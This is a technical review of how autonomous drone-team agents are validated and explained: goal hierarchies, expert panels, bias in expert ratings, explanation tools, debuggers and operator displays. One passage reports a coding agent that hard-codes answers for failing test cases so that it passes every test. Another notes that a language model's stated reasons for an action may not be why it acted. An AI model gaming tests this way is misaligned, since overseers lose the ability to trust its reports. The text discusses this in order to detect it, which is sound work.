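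The software can therefore treat an abstract goal as achieved when it isn't, if the list of goals beneath it is incomplete. A drone that keeps clear of missiles, other aircraft and the ground may still be losing lift because ice is forming on its wings, but the software would treat Flight Safety as achieved. A domain expert who understands flying can look for such gaps, without knowing how to program, by asking for each abstract goal whether the drones could achieve everything below it and still fail at the goal itself.

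Two further relations connect goals on the same level and set their order in time. BEFORE means that the drones must achieve one goal once before they pursue another. For example, they must achieve Team Building before they pursue Team Maintenance. ALWAYS means that they must achieve the first goal and maintain it for as long as they pursue the second, as with Team Maintenance and Mission Area Reconnaissance.

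The two relations are easy to confuse in conversation because an operator who says "you need a team before you can search" could mean either. If the developers chose BEFORE, the drones would form a team, start searching and continue even after the team had broken up. A simulated mission in which every drone survived would not reveal the mistake, but an operator who knew what the two labels meant could quickly find it on the diagram.

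The hierarchy also controls the running system. The developers added a high-priority task that checks, at every update, which goals the drones have achieved, then uses the relations between the goals to determine which goal should come first. This task works with any hierarchy, so the developers can change the drones' behaviour by changing the goals and relations, without changing the evaluation code. People who review the hierarchy are therefore reviewing the structure that sets the drones' priorities, provided the developers have transferred it correctly from the diagram to the software.

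When the experts approve the hierarchy, however, they approve which goals the drones pursue, why and when, but not the detailed steps, which are in the plans. Two drones with the same hierarchy might avoid a missile unit in different ways, one by turning back and the other by dropping into a valley. Winikoff and Cranefield counted an enormous number of paths, and most of them come from choosing and retrying plans, which a reviewer of the goals alone does not see.

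### Tracing the loss of a drone

Reichel and colleagues illustrate the two relations with the destruction of a drone. For a team of two radar drones and two camera drones, one of which is shot down during the first pass, the example would run roughly as follows.

1. The other drones stop receiving messages from the lost one. Simple if-then rules, which run alongside the agent's other tasks, record the change on its blackboard.
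2. At the next update, the evaluation task finds that the team is no longer complete, so the drones no longer achieve Team Maintenance.
3. Mission Area Reconnaissance depends on Team Maintenance through an ALWAYS relation. The drones suspend the reconnaissance.
4. The three surviving drones rebuild the team and divide the remaining work among themselves.
5. They achieve Team Maintenance again and resume the reconnaissance. If the survivors cannot reach the mission goal in any configuration, they end the mission instead.

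Going through the steps like this lets domain experts and operators object to specific behaviour, such as the pause in the third step. During the first pass, each drone searches its own sector alone, so three drones would stop useful work because a fourth had gone down somewhere else. An operator might want them to finish their sectors first, but a domain expert might prefer the pause if whatever destroyed the fourth drone could also reach the others.

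At the first step, a silent drone may only have lost its data link. If the others rebuild the team without it, two drones may search the same sector without the rest knowing about one of them. The experts would have to say how long the team should wait before rebuilding, and what a drone that has lost contact should do in the meantime.

A developer might notice a gap in the fourth step. BEFORE requires the drones to achieve Team Building only once, and they did so at the start of the mission. Reichel and colleagues call it obvious that the survivors must rebuild the team, but BEFORE does not make them do it. The software must also treat the old team as no longer built once a member is missing. People with different knowledge can thus find three different problems in the same five steps without running a simulation.

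### What the evaluation showed

A drone operator monitored the project's simulated missions, which generally ran in accordance with the operational requirements.

"Generally" implies exceptions, but neither paper describes them. Reichel and colleagues do not report how many missions they ran, how many went wrong, or how many experts and operators took part. They also did not compare OpCog with another process, for example by having a second group of developers build the same drone team from a written specification. The evaluation shows that the process can lead to a working prototype, but it remains unknown whether it finds more mistakes than ordinary development, or finds them sooner.

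Who judged the missions also matters. If the operator who supplied the order of the goals later watched the drones follow it and approved, that would show that the developers had understood the instructions, but it would be weak evidence that the instructions were good. Showing that they were good would take an operator who had played no part in the design. Operators also lost their overview when the team had more than six drones, so their approval would be little evidence that missions with larger teams went well.

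### When an operator reorders the goals

The operator could easily put the mission above flight safety, which helps with validation because people often find out what they want by watching a system do something else. An operator who sees the drones turn away from a missile unit can reverse the priorities, run the same mission again and compare the results. The reversed priorities may even be the right ones, since an air force might willingly lose an unmanned aircraft to find a launcher that threatens crewed aircraft.

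But Flight Safety is an abstract goal that includes both Threat Avoidance and Collision Avoidance. An operator who lowers its priority with only missiles in mind also lowers the priority of avoiding other aircraft and the ground. This contradicts the first phase, in which the domain experts listed Collision Avoidance among the requirements that the drones must meet at all times. Reichel and colleagues describe no step at which anyone would notice the contradiction. One remedy would be to let operators reorder Threat Avoidance but not Collision Avoidance.

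The change also affects the evidence from earlier tests. Suppose the team had flown 300 simulated missions without losing a drone, which would normally support a claim that fewer than 1 percent of missions end in a loss. In all of them, the drones put flight safety first and broke off when a missile unit came too close. None of the missions shows what happens when a drone keeps going, so the 1 percent claim no longer applies. But a test showing that the drones merge radar and camera data correctly is still valid if the merging software and its inputs haven't changed.

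The developers would have to record which tests depend on which goals and relations to know which results still count. Without that record, the cautious course is to repeat every test, and an authority would have to decide whether its approval still stood. This work grows quickly as the operator gets more freedom. An operator who could arrange five goals in any order would have 120 possible orders, each in effect a different specification. Developers could thoroughly test a handful of approved orders and let operators choose among them, but this would remove some of the flexibility that impressed the operator.

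### Rating answers without knowing who gave them

OpCog relies on experts to recognise good behaviour but has no procedure for cases in which they disagree or are prejudiced against machines. Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, propose such a procedure, modelled on the Turing test. They designed it for expert systems, which answer questions in a specialist field by applying stored rules. A panel of experts works in four steps.

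1. Each expert on the panel solves a set of test cases, and so does the system.
2. The organisers remove the names from the answers and mix them at random.
3. Each expert rates every answer, including his or her own, and states how certain the rating is.
4. The organisers combine the ratings into a score for the system on each case.

For the drone team, one case might be a drone low on fuel with two unidentified targets ahead. The panel members don't know which answer came from the machine, so they cannot mark it down for being a machine's. The human answers also serve as a comparison, because if they get poor ratings too, the case may simply be hard.

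The ratings do not all count equally. Knauf and colleagues weight each one by the expert's competence on that particular case and by the stated certainty. The system's score on a case is

v = Σ(kᵢ · sᵢ · rᵢ) / Σ(kᵢ · sᵢ)

where kᵢ is the competence of expert i on the case, sᵢ the expert's certainty and rᵢ the rating given to the system's answer. All three lie between 0 and 1. Say that one expert rates the drones' answer 1, with a competence of 0.9 and full certainty. Two others rate it 0. The second expert has a competence of 0.6 and a certainty of 0.5, and the third has a competence of 0.3 and full certainty. The weights are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and the score is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. A plain average would have been 0.33.

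The result therefore depends heavily on the competence estimates. Knauf and colleagues base them on whether the expert admitted to not knowing the answer, how the expert behaved while rating (for instance, whether they marked down their own answer after seeing the others), and how the other experts rated the expert's answer. Including the other experts' ratings is reasonable when most of the panel is right, but an expert who alone knows about a new type of launcher may get poor ratings from everyone else and so lose weight on the case where that knowledge matters. The method also assumes that the panel as a whole knows all the right answers, even though no single member does. If nobody has encountered the new launcher, the panel can agree on a wrong answer.

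Knauf and colleagues also use the scores to repair the system. For each rule, they average the scores of the cases that used it. If another answer earned better ratings than the one the rule produced, they call the rule "guilty" and replace it. If the panel preferred the same alternative in every case, the new rule gives that answer; otherwise, the method splits the rule into several with narrower conditions. The process can then start again with the improved rules. For an aircraft, each repair would also raise doubts about the earlier test evidence, because those tests used the old rules.

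A drone mission fits this scheme less well than a question with one answer, because the drones make many decisions that affect each other. Testers could freeze a mission at an important decision and ask the panel what should happen next. This would validate only single decisions, so testers could miss a series of acceptable choices that adds up to a poor mission. An agent that uses a language model would need to answer each case several times.

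Checking behaviour with domain experts takes considerable work. The smallest branch-coverage suite in Winikoff's calculations has 141 cases. A panel of five would have to produce 705 answers for it, then give up to 4,230 ratings of those answers and the system's own. Knauf and colleagues therefore start from a nearly exhaustive set of cases and reduce it to a manageable one.

In a later paper, *Toward reducing human involvement in validation of knowledge-based systems*, Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez (2007) acknowledge that experts have limited time and often disagree with each other and with their own earlier opinions. They propose storing the panel's past judgements for reuse and building a software stand-in for each expert, which learns from that expert's record and can temporarily replace the expert. The stored judgements would help to show where an expert has changed position. The stand-ins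 are harder to justify for safety evidence, because their opinions come from cases the humans have already considered, and a fresh human opinion would be most valuable in a new situation.

### Using one round of checks to plan the next

No panel can fully examine every version a development project produces. Batarseh and Gonzalez (2013), in *Incremental Lifecycle Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems Through CommonKADS*, use the results of earlier test cases to choose later ones. CommonKADS is a widely used method for building systems that apply expert knowledge. Its users describe a system in six models, covering the organisation, the tasks, the people and programs that carry them out, the knowledge, the communication and the technical design.

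Batarseh's dissertation describes three activities that the project repeats in cycles. First, the developers extract test cases from the models. An expert and a developer then inspect the analysis and the design by hand. Finally, a program selects the test cases for the next round. The importance of each case depends on how critical the case is, how often the situation occurs, how much the case matters in the field and what it depends on. This importance rises or falls with the result of each run. The developers also count how often they have run each case, which helps them spot problems that persist from one version to the next.

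The method would suit OpCog, whose phases already produce documents from which developers could extract test cases. For example, they could test the Team Reconfiguration requirement by removing a radar drone and checking whether the others regroup. If the others fail to regroup, the developers can give that case and related ones more weight in the next round. An expert who misunderstood the developers in the first phase would see the consequences in an early test case, before anyone had built plans based on the misunderstanding. Batarseh argues that such errors become harder to identify the longer they stay in the design.

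He also argues that the method solves the problem of coverage, because the six models contain all the knowledge that goes into the system. But the method covers only what somebody has put into the models. If neither the experts nor the developers thought of a jammed data link, no model will include it and the method will produce no test case for it. He tried the method on a prototype system for housing, in which first the developer and then human test subjects planted errors. Planted errors can show how well a method finds departures from a correct specification, but not whether it would reveal that the specification had left something out.

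These methods have received little attention since. *Validation of knowledge-based systems (2015)*, a review of the field, reports that research on the subject fell drastically over the preceding decade.

### How far experts agree

All of these procedures end with an expert judging whether some behaviour is right. Goerger describes this as the most common way to validate models of human behaviour. The organisation in charge often selects experts for their availability, expertise and familiarity with simulations. It is not required to train them for the task and does not routinely do so. Campbell and Bolton (2005), in *Validating Human Behavior Representations*, note general agreement that such validation is difficult, costly and rarely done well.

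Goerger, McGinnis and Darken (2004), in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, measured how reliable the experts are. They recruited 182 US Army infantry lieutenants and captains with experience of urban warfare. The officers watched simulated soldiers carry out two attacks and one defence in a computer model of a 28-building training village, which most of them could be expected to know. They then answered 159 questions on forms adapted from the Army's own checklists for assessing real soldiers. The researchers told some officers that they were watching a recreation of a live exercise and others that it was a pure simulation. They also gave different groups rating scales with two, five or seven points.

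The researchers then looked for four patterns that they regarded as bias.

| Bias | How the researchers identified it | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Gave no definite verdict on at least 20 percent of the questions | 23 (13%) |
| Anchoring | Stuck to an early verdict in more than 90 percent of later answers, despite seeing behaviour that contradicted it | 30 (16%) |
| Confirmation | Gave an overall verdict that did not fit the trend of their own ratings of the parts | 55 (30%) |
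| Contrast | Became much harsher or more lenient partway through, discounting the evidence for their first opinion | 5 (3%) |

Of the officers, 97 (53 percent) showed at least one of these patterns. That figure may overstate the problem, because some of the patterns have innocent explanations. An officer who rated most of a squad's actions as good but failed the squad for leaving a doorway uncovered would count as showing confirmation bias, though many soldiers would call that sound judgement. The researchers suggest letting experts give some items more weight than others.

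The disagreement between officers is harder to explain away, since they were all watching the same behaviour. The researchers found the group's answers inconsistent on 50 of the 159 questions, even though the officers had a detailed official checklist. McNally suggests that military models are easier to validate than others because developers can compare them with defined tactics, but concedes that people do not always follow the tactics and that some situations fall outside them. The officers' answers suggest that experts apply even written standards differently.

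The rating scale had a large effect on the results. Goerger and colleagues converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1, where 0.667 or more was a pass and less than 0.5 was a fail. For the overall verdict on the individual soldiers' skills, the two groups with a pass-or-fail scale gave averages of 0.92 and 0.82. Of the four groups with finer scales, one had an average that just reached the pass mark, two had averages between pass and fail, and one had a failing average of 0.48. Some of the gap is arithmetic, because a hesitant pass counts as a full 1 on a two-point scale and as less on a longer one. Even so, the choice of scale could have changed the verdict on the same simulated soldiers.

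The results also depended on the choice of judges. When the researchers removed the 97 officers with signs of bias, the average on that question rose from 0.68 to 0.80. Across all groups and overall questions, six averages moved from a fail to a pass. The remaining officers also agreed more closely with the researchers' own answer key. This supports screening experts, but letting a developer do it after seeing the ratings would be risky, because screening made the model look better in this study. The exclusion criteria should be set before any ratings are collected.

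On the seven-point scale, the same number of officers showed signs of bias whether they believed they were assessing real or simulated soldiers. Hiding the source of an answer may therefore matter less than Knauf and colleagues supposed, at least for this kind of bias. However, the belief did have some effect on how close the officers' overall verdicts came to the answer key, and the experiment did not ask them to compare a machine's solution with a human one. Blinding a panel takes little extra effort once it has produced its own answers, so this result is no reason to drop blinding.

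The percentages from infantry officers judging figures on a map may not carry over to drone operators judging a team of aircraft. But the drone project also had a simulation and a specification and asked people whether the two matched, and it appears to have relied on very few people. A developer who consults a single operator cannot discover disagreement between operators or tell an unusual opinion from a requirement.

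Goerger and colleagues recommend training the experts with examples of poor, fair and excellent performance, and defining each point on the rating scale. For the drones, a form could define the top rating for regrouping as "every subteam has a radar and a camera drone again within two minutes" instead of "good". Goerger and colleagues also propose software that warns experts when their overall verdict doesn't match their detailed ratings, so they can correct or explain the mismatch. An explanation would distinguish the officer who cared about the uncovered doorway from one who had lost track of the answers.

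Better forms cannot supply information that the display leaves out. One officer answered only 16 of the 159 questions because he felt that the simulation had not given him enough information to assess the rest. The researchers counted him as biased, but he may have been right. An expert who sees a drone turn away from a target has similar difficulty judging the move if the display does not show what the drone believed.

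## Showing why an agent acted

Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, argues that an agent is difficult to validate by watching it from outside, because its behaviour depends on how it interprets the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment. He was writing about simulated fighter pilots used for military training and for trying out tactics, but the reconnaissance drones pose the same problem.

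Suppose a camera drone turns away from a target it was sent to photograph. The turn is right if the drone correctly believes that a missile unit is guarding the target, but a mistake if it wrongly believes that another drone has already photographed the target. Both turns look the same on a map. An expert might even approve of the mistaken one if a missile unit that the drone never detected is nearby. On a later mission without a missile unit, the same false belief would leave a target unidentified.

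An observer could in principle tell the two reasons apart without seeing the drone's beliefs, by running the mission again with the missile unit removed. A test will reveal the difference if it covers a situation where the reasons lead to different behaviour, and if they never do, the difference hardly matters. But the tester has to think of the right situation, and even a small BDI agent can have trillions of paths. A display of the drone's beliefs could reveal the false belief in the first run.

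The same argument now arises for agents that use language models. *Position* (2026), which calls for tests of AI agents' behavior as well as their results, describes two agents that each fix a bug in a program. One repairs the underlying fault and the other hard-codes answers for the failing cases, but both versions pass every test. A reviewer can find this difference in the finished code, but a drone's turn leaves nothing comparable to inspect, so developers have to record the reasons for it during the flight.

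### From a log to an answer

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, built such a record for robots controlled by a BDI program. It covers changes to beliefs and goals, the plans usable at each decision, the plan the agent chose and the actions it took. Each intention is numbered, because an agent may switch between several and an explanation has to follow the right one.

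For the drone that turned away, a simplified log might look like this:

1. Belief added: there is a missile unit near target 7 (message from drone 2).
2. Goal adopted: identify target 7.
3. Usable plans: high pass; hand over to another drone.
4. Plan chosen: high pass.
5. Plan failed: cloud hid the target.
6. Plan chosen: hand over to another drone.
7. Action: turn to heading 210.

The drone also has a plan for a low pass, but may use it only if it knows of no missile unit near the target. The log doesn't need an entry for this rejected plan, because software can compare the usable plans with the full plan library.

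In *Debugging is explaining* (2012), Koen Hindriks proposed using an agent's beliefs, goals and rules to answer "why?" questions. Winikoff (2017) defined the idea formally in *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*. He treats an explanation of an action as an earlier point where the run could have gone differently in a way that would have prevented the action. There are usually many such points, so his software gives the nearest ones and lets the programmer then ask about those.

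To explain a step, the software looks up the goal behind it, the condition that made the plan usable, and whether the plan's earlier steps succeeded. It also checks why the agent didn't use the plans listed before this one, each of which must have been unusable or have failed. If an expert asked why the drone turned, the software would answer that the drone was handing over target 7 because the low pass was ruled out by a missile unit and the high pass had failed.

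Winikoff's method allows three reasons why an agent did not take a particular step: the plan containing the step was unusable, that plan failed before the agent reached the step, or another plan succeeded first. The drone made no low pass because the plan was unusable. The expert could then ask why the drone believed there was a missile unit near the target, and would learn that the belief came from drone 2. If the expert knew that drone 2 had seen only a decoy, they would have found the fault.

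Winikoff demonstrates the method on a program for a robot that fetches coloured blocks. The robot was already holding one block when it tried to pick up another. After four questions, the programmer learned that a condition of the plan had been true since the start of the run, which seemed odd. The condition checked only that the robot wasn't holding the block it was about to fetch, when it should have checked that the robot wasn't holding any block.

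Domain experts need these answers in their own vocabulary. Koeman and colleagues use a dictionary in which developers write an ordinary phrase for each term in the program. They tried it on an agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, where "enactRoute(route2, t2)" became "enact route2 with target t2". They also leave out details they expect only programmers to want, such as the success of earlier steps. Each explanation ends with the reason for choosing the plan unless the user asks for more. Their prototype does not answer "why not?" questions.

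The dictionary can also hide a mismatch between the program and the expert's view, for instance on how many radar reports it takes to locate a target. Someone other than the program's developer should therefore check the dictionary with the expert.

### Replaying a decision with a fact removed

Johnson's own explanation system, Debrief, doesn't keep a complete record of the rules that the agent used. He notes that explanations based on such records tend to fail because they contain too much programming detail and too little about the task. Debrief worked with TacAir-Soar, a program built on Soar that flew simulated fighters. It stored the facts that had changed at each important decision, so that it could later reconstruct the situation. When a user selected a decision, Debrief worked through it in four steps:

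1. It ran the decision again in the reconstructed situation, disconnected from the simulator, to confirm that the agent would make the same choice.
2. It removed one fact and ran the decision again.
3. If the choice changed, it marked the fact as a reason and noted what the agent would have done instead.
4. It repeated this for other facts, and for the details of any fact that had several parts.

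Debrief needed seven of these altered reruns to explain a pilot's decision to start using its weapons. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five showed which of its properties mattered, such as that it was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown closer first in slightly different circumstances.

Johnson acknowledges that the method may miss a reason when that reason is the absence of something, such as there being no missile unit near a target. Developers can work around this by recording the absence as an explicit value. The method can also miss reasons because it removes facts one at a time. Suppose a drone turns back when it is low on fuel or when there is a missile unit ahead, and both are true. The drone would still turn back if either fact alone were removed, so the method would list neither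 as a reason.

### Panels and charts

VISTA is a toolkit for building displays that show an agent's goals, its perceptions and the other agents around it. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006), in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, extended it to answer questions. They thought Debrief was too closely tied to its agent and slowed the agent down, so they used a separate program that reconstructs the agent's reasons from its log.

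A user can pause a recording of an air-combat mission and click on an aircraft or a goal. A panel then offers only questions that make sense at that moment, such as why the agent is pursuing the goal and why it is not pursuing an alternative. The log doesn't contain all the answers, so developers also supply facts about aircraft and weapons and a description of the agent's design and the reasons for it.

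This arrangement makes it easier to use the same explanation program with different agents. Taylor and colleagues accept that it also leaves the program a step removed from the agent's internal workings. If developers changed a plan but forgot to update the design description, the panel could show the reasons for the old plan.

CaDaDis adds charts to VISTA. *Categorical Data Displays Generated from Three Architectures Illustrate Their Behavior* (Tor, Haynes and colleagues, 2004) uses it mainly to draw a chart with one row for each type of action and a mark each time the agent takes that action. For a simulated tank, the chart has a long flat stretch while the tank waits, then spikes when it recognises an opponent and decides to attack. A chart of a program working on an unsolvable sliding-tile puzzle made it easy to see that the program was looping. But an agent with only one type of action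 produced a flat line, and Tor and colleagues concluded that such charts need more detail.

CaDaDis also offers a standard task chart, which shows how tasks depend on each other, and a time chart, which shows how long each action takes. Nobody had yet connected an agent to either chart.

These charts show when an agent acted, which may suggest a reason but does not establish one. If nobody specifies how the actions depend on each other, CaDaDis can draw a line from each action to the next. A reader who sees a line from "receive message" to "turn" might conclude that the message caused the turn, when the message only came first.

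### Stepping backwards through a run

Programmers usually look for a fault by rerunning the program until the fault reappears. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, measured how well this works on students' programs, written in the agent language GOAL, for simulated robots that fetch blocks. For the 84 programs with a single agent, one run was enough to reproduce all the known failures. For the 42 programs with three agents, reproducing them took 11 runs on average and as many as 300 in a few cases.

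They therefore built a debugger that records a run and lets the programmer step backwards through it. It saves incoming events, changes to beliefs and goals, and the agent's place in the code. A table shows these elements in rows and the steps of the run in columns, and clicking a cell restores the agent's state at that step.

Recording a run slowed the agents by about 10 percent, whereas comparable tools for general-purpose languages slow programs by a factor of 2 to 300. Saving the agent's complete state at every step would have reduced the number of decision cycles by almost 90 percent. Keeping the slowdown small is important for a drone team because slower agents exchange messages at different times, which could change the behaviour the log was meant to explain. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker found that the same failures occurred with and without recording.

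Springer, Nguyen and Lethin designed a similar tool for Soar in *Runtime Verification of Cognitive Applications*, with drone mission planning as the test case. When the agent breaks a stated rule, the tool is meant to trace the data behind the error without anyone having to reproduce it.

In *An algorithmic debugging approach for BDI agents*, Ahlbrecht describes a debugger that arranges the goals from a recorded run in a tree and asks the programmer whether the agent achieved them. If the agent achieved a goal, the debugger skips everything below it; otherwise, it moves down to the subgoals. In his example, a robot failed to deliver a packaged block, and four answers led the programmer to the packaging plan, in which the robot put the block down and never picked it up again. A domain expert could answer many such questions about a drone without reading its code.

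Ahlbrecht's shortcut assumes no faults beneath a goal the agent achieved. A drone that nearly hits another on the way to its target can still photograph the target, and the debugger would then skip the near miss. Failure handling also makes the method less useful, because repeated attempts at the same goal can turn the tree into a long chain that the programmer has to follow step by step.

*The Requirement Gatherers' Approach to the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest Scenario* (2020) describes one team's use of Jason's tool for inspecting the state of individual agents. The team found the tool very helpful with a single simple agent, but time-consuming and troublesome once there were several agents with more complex behaviour.

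### Whether people find more faults

These tools serve different people, and few of their developers tested whether they help.

| Tool | Main users | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Debrief | Domain experts and trainees | Comments from fighter pilots |
| VISTA with explanations | Testers, developers and domain experts | Comparison with 12 people |
| CaDaDis | Developers of cognitive models | Example charts |
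| Winikoff's "why?" questions | Programmers | One worked example |
| "Why did you do that?" button | Operators and other end users | Comments from the developers of the inspection agent |
| Backward debugger for GOAL | Programmers | Tests of speed and repeatability; no user study |
| Ahlbrecht's debugger | Programmers | One worked example |

Johnson tried Debrief with US Naval Reserve fighter pilots and reports that its explanations were extremely helpful for validating the agent and building confidence in it. The pilots often wanted to challenge statements in the explanations, so he added questions about the agent's beliefs. He gives no scores and had no comparison group without Debrief. The pilots' greater confidence would have been justified only if the agent was flying well.

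Taylor and colleagues compared two equal groups, one using the panel with explanations and the other using a reduced version. The participants were six software testers and six engineers who had programmed such agents. They read a description of how a simulated pilot should intercept an enemy aircraft, then watched three recordings. In one the pilot acted correctly, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in the third it began the intercept too early.

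Both groups did well when mistakes were visible in the pilot's actions. Some errors were subtle or impossible to see from outside, such as when the pilot took the right action for the wrong reason. Participants with the explanations described the pilot's reasoning better, identified times and distances more accurately and performed more consistently across the recordings. These results support Johnson's argument, although Taylor and colleagues report no scores and each combination of display and profession had only three people.

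The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. Only the fuller panel displayed the enemy's range and bearing and the mission's milestones, which could account for the better answers about times and distances. The participants checked the pilot against a written description of correct behaviour, which is verification rather than validation, and no domain experts were available.

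Studies of ordinary programs have found larger effects. Winikoff cites Andrew Ko and Brad Myers's tests of Whyline, a tool that answers "why?" and "why not?" questions about a program's behaviour. It cut debugging time by a factor of eight for programs in the teaching language Alice. In a Java test, novices with the tool were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. These results are encouraging for BDI tools based on the same idea, but looking for coding errors is a different task from judging tactics, as pilots do.

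Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested AgentStepper, a debugger for agents that use language models, on twelve people. It shows the exchanges between the model, the surrounding program and its tools, and lets a developer pause the agent, step through its actions and edit what the model receives. The agents in the study wrote and repaired software. Participants using AgentStepper found bugs in the agents' programs 60 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for those who inspected raw logs. Their average score for understanding what an agent had done was 67 percent, compared with 64 percent for those using logs.

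People may feel that they understand an agent better when they don't. Tor and colleagues say cautiously that people who saw earlier graphical displays "at least thought they understood the models more", and that some also learned something new. AgentStepper's results suggest that a tool can make people feel much better without helping them understand much more. Average frustration was 2.4 on a seven-point scale with the tool and 5.4 without it, but the difference in understanding was only three points, which means little with twelve people. The tool did have a practical benefit, since participants who used it found more bugs.

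Surveys of what people prefer don't show whether an explanation or a debugger helps anyone find more faults. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found that participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included what the agent values, and that explanations with a single reason seemed too short. In an earlier study of debuggers, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker found that agent programmers preferred stepping through the source code to stepping only through the agent's decision cycle. Such preferences still matter because people may not use a tool they dislike.

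A prediction test would measure understanding more directly. Testers could stop a simulated mission just before a decision and ask domain experts what the drone will do next. One group would see only the map, while the other would also see the drone's beliefs, goals and usable plans. If the second group felt better informed but predicted no better, the display would have raised their confidence without improving their understanding. Neither Taylor and colleagues nor Hutter and Pradel gave their participants this task.

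### Explanations that a language model writes afterwards

Winikoff's software explains why a BDI agent chose a plan by reporting conditions that the agent's program evaluated. The explanation may be incomplete, and the belief behind it may be false, but the agent did use that belief to make the choice. Debrief worked out its explanations after the event, but tested each reason by rerunning the same decision program.

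An agent built on a language model has no comparable list of conditions. Hutter and Pradel point out that much of its behaviour emerges from the interaction of the model, the program around it and the environment, rather than being explicitly programmed. AgentStepper can record exactly what text the model received and returned, and which tool the program then called. This record is reliable, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its reply.

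The runs can also be very long. Hutter and Pradel cite averages of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per run, depending on the agent. AgentStepper therefore uses a language model to summarise each event in one sentence, focusing on what changed since the previous event. Because a summary may omit or misstate an important detail, developers can also open the full text. An operator supervising a drone in flight would rarely have time to read the full text.

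Another problem is that the reasons a model gives afterwards may not be why it acted. Suppose a language model steers the camera drone and receives text containing a warning about a missile unit. The drone turns away, and the operator asks why. The model can cite the warning because it is in the text and is a plausible reason, whether or not it influenced the turn. The same is true of reasons the model writes down before it acts, although the log would at least show that it didn't make them up in response to the question.

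Developers could check the stated reason with Johnson's method, by removing the warning and running the decision again. They would need many runs with and without it, because the model's choices can vary on the same input. If the drone turned away in 90 of 100 runs with the warning and in 88 without it, the warning would explain very little, however convincing the model's account sounded. If the figures were 90 and 5, the warning would clearly have mattered. The test would still be unreliable for absent facts and for reasons that can stand in for each other.

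Designs that pass a language model's suggestions through explicit rules make it possible to explain partly why an agent acted. A log could accurately show why the rules accepted a drone's turn, for example, because the drone had enough fuel and the new heading kept it inside its sector. But it would not show why the model suggested the turn.

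## Showing an operator what a whole team is doing

The German developers also found that operators could no longer maintain overall situational awareness once a simulated mission had more than six drones, as Reichel and colleagues report in their companion paper. Situational awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Operators can lose it while every drone is still in view, for example if they see eight symbols on a map but don't know which drones are working together.

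The number six is a rough observation from one simulator. Reichel and colleagues do not say how they measured awareness or how many operators lost it. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the number of robots one person can supervise varies widely with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour.

### Two explanations for one finding

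Reichel and colleagues found larger scenarios difficult to evaluate. In *OpCog*, they attribute this to the drones' complex overall behaviour. In the companion paper, published the same year, they mainly blame the user interface. Both papers recommend work on visualisation, but the explanations call for different remedies.

If the interface was the problem, a better display should let operators follow larger teams without changes to the agents. If the behaviour was too complex, a better display might not be enough, and the developers might have to simplify how the drones cooperate, for instance by keeping the same subteams for the whole mission. The number of possible pairings grows quickly with team size. Three radar drones and three camera drones can form pairs in 6 ways, four of each in 24 ways and six of each in 720.

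An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the display and the drones' behaviour independently. Operators would supervise teams of four to twelve drones, using the original display in half the missions and a redesigned one in the rest. With each display, the drones would sometimes keep to separate sectors and sometimes form and re-form subteams. The testers would stop the simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask which drones were working together, which targets no drone was covering and what a particular drone would do next.

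If the interface was the problem, the new display should improve operators' answers for large teams even when the subteams keep changing. If complexity was the problem, operators should cope with twelve independent drones on the old display but struggle with twelve drones that keep regrouping on either display. Both causes could also contribute.

### Why this weakens validation

An operator who loses track of the team during a real mission may intervene too late, and an expert who loses track during a test cannot judge whether the team behaved well. The German project relied partly on an operator's view of simulated missions, so its check was weakest for the largest teams, whose members have the most opportunities to interfere with each other.

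Automatic checks for near misses or missing cameras work as well with twelve drones as with four. But a person has to judge whether the team divided the targets sensibly, and to do that they must be able to follow what happened.

Testers have an advantage over operators because they can pause, slow down and replay a recording. An expert could watch a twelve-drone mission three times, following four drones each time, but might still miss a conflict between two drones they had followed in different viewings.

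The simulation may also become less realistic as the team grows. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes RISE, a system that the US company Northrop Grumman developed for commanding robot swarms. Its detailed simulator ran nearly the same software as the real robots, but one computer could handle only about ten of them. To simulate a hundred or more, the developers used simplified programs that imitated the robots' usual responses. An expert who approved such a mission would be relying partly on how accurately those programs imitated the robots.

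### What a team display has to show

A map shows where the drones are. To judge the team, an operator also needs to know each drone's role, the team's goal and which drones are responsible for each target. Without the last of these, the operator can't tell a target that no drone is responsible for from one whose drones are still on their way.

The display also has to show where the drones' beliefs disagree. Two drones may each believe that the other is covering a target. If the display merged their reports into one picture, the target would appear covered. The software should compare the drones' beliefs and highlight any difference that could affect a decision.

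Operators need to see what the drones will do next, which can be hard to show. *A Generic Cognitive System Architecture Applied to the UAV Flight Guidance Domain* (Brüggenwirth, Strenzke and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulated drone with two goals: to take the shortest way home and to keep its distance from missile sites. It flew straight home until it came too close to a site, turned away, then headed home again. The resulting path looked much like an ideal curve around the sites, but the drone had not planned it. Because it did not look ahead, it could also end up flying in loops. A display that drew a smooth route home would show a plan that did not exist. A more accurate display would show the drone's current goal and what would make it switch to the other.

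The display must show when the team departs from its plan. In Brüggenwirth and colleagues' design, an agent records the situation it expects at each stage of a plan. If the real situation differs, the agent makes a new plan, or it may ask the operator for instructions. A display could use the same comparison to show the operator where a mission has started to go wrong.

### Grouping, timelines, alerts and replay

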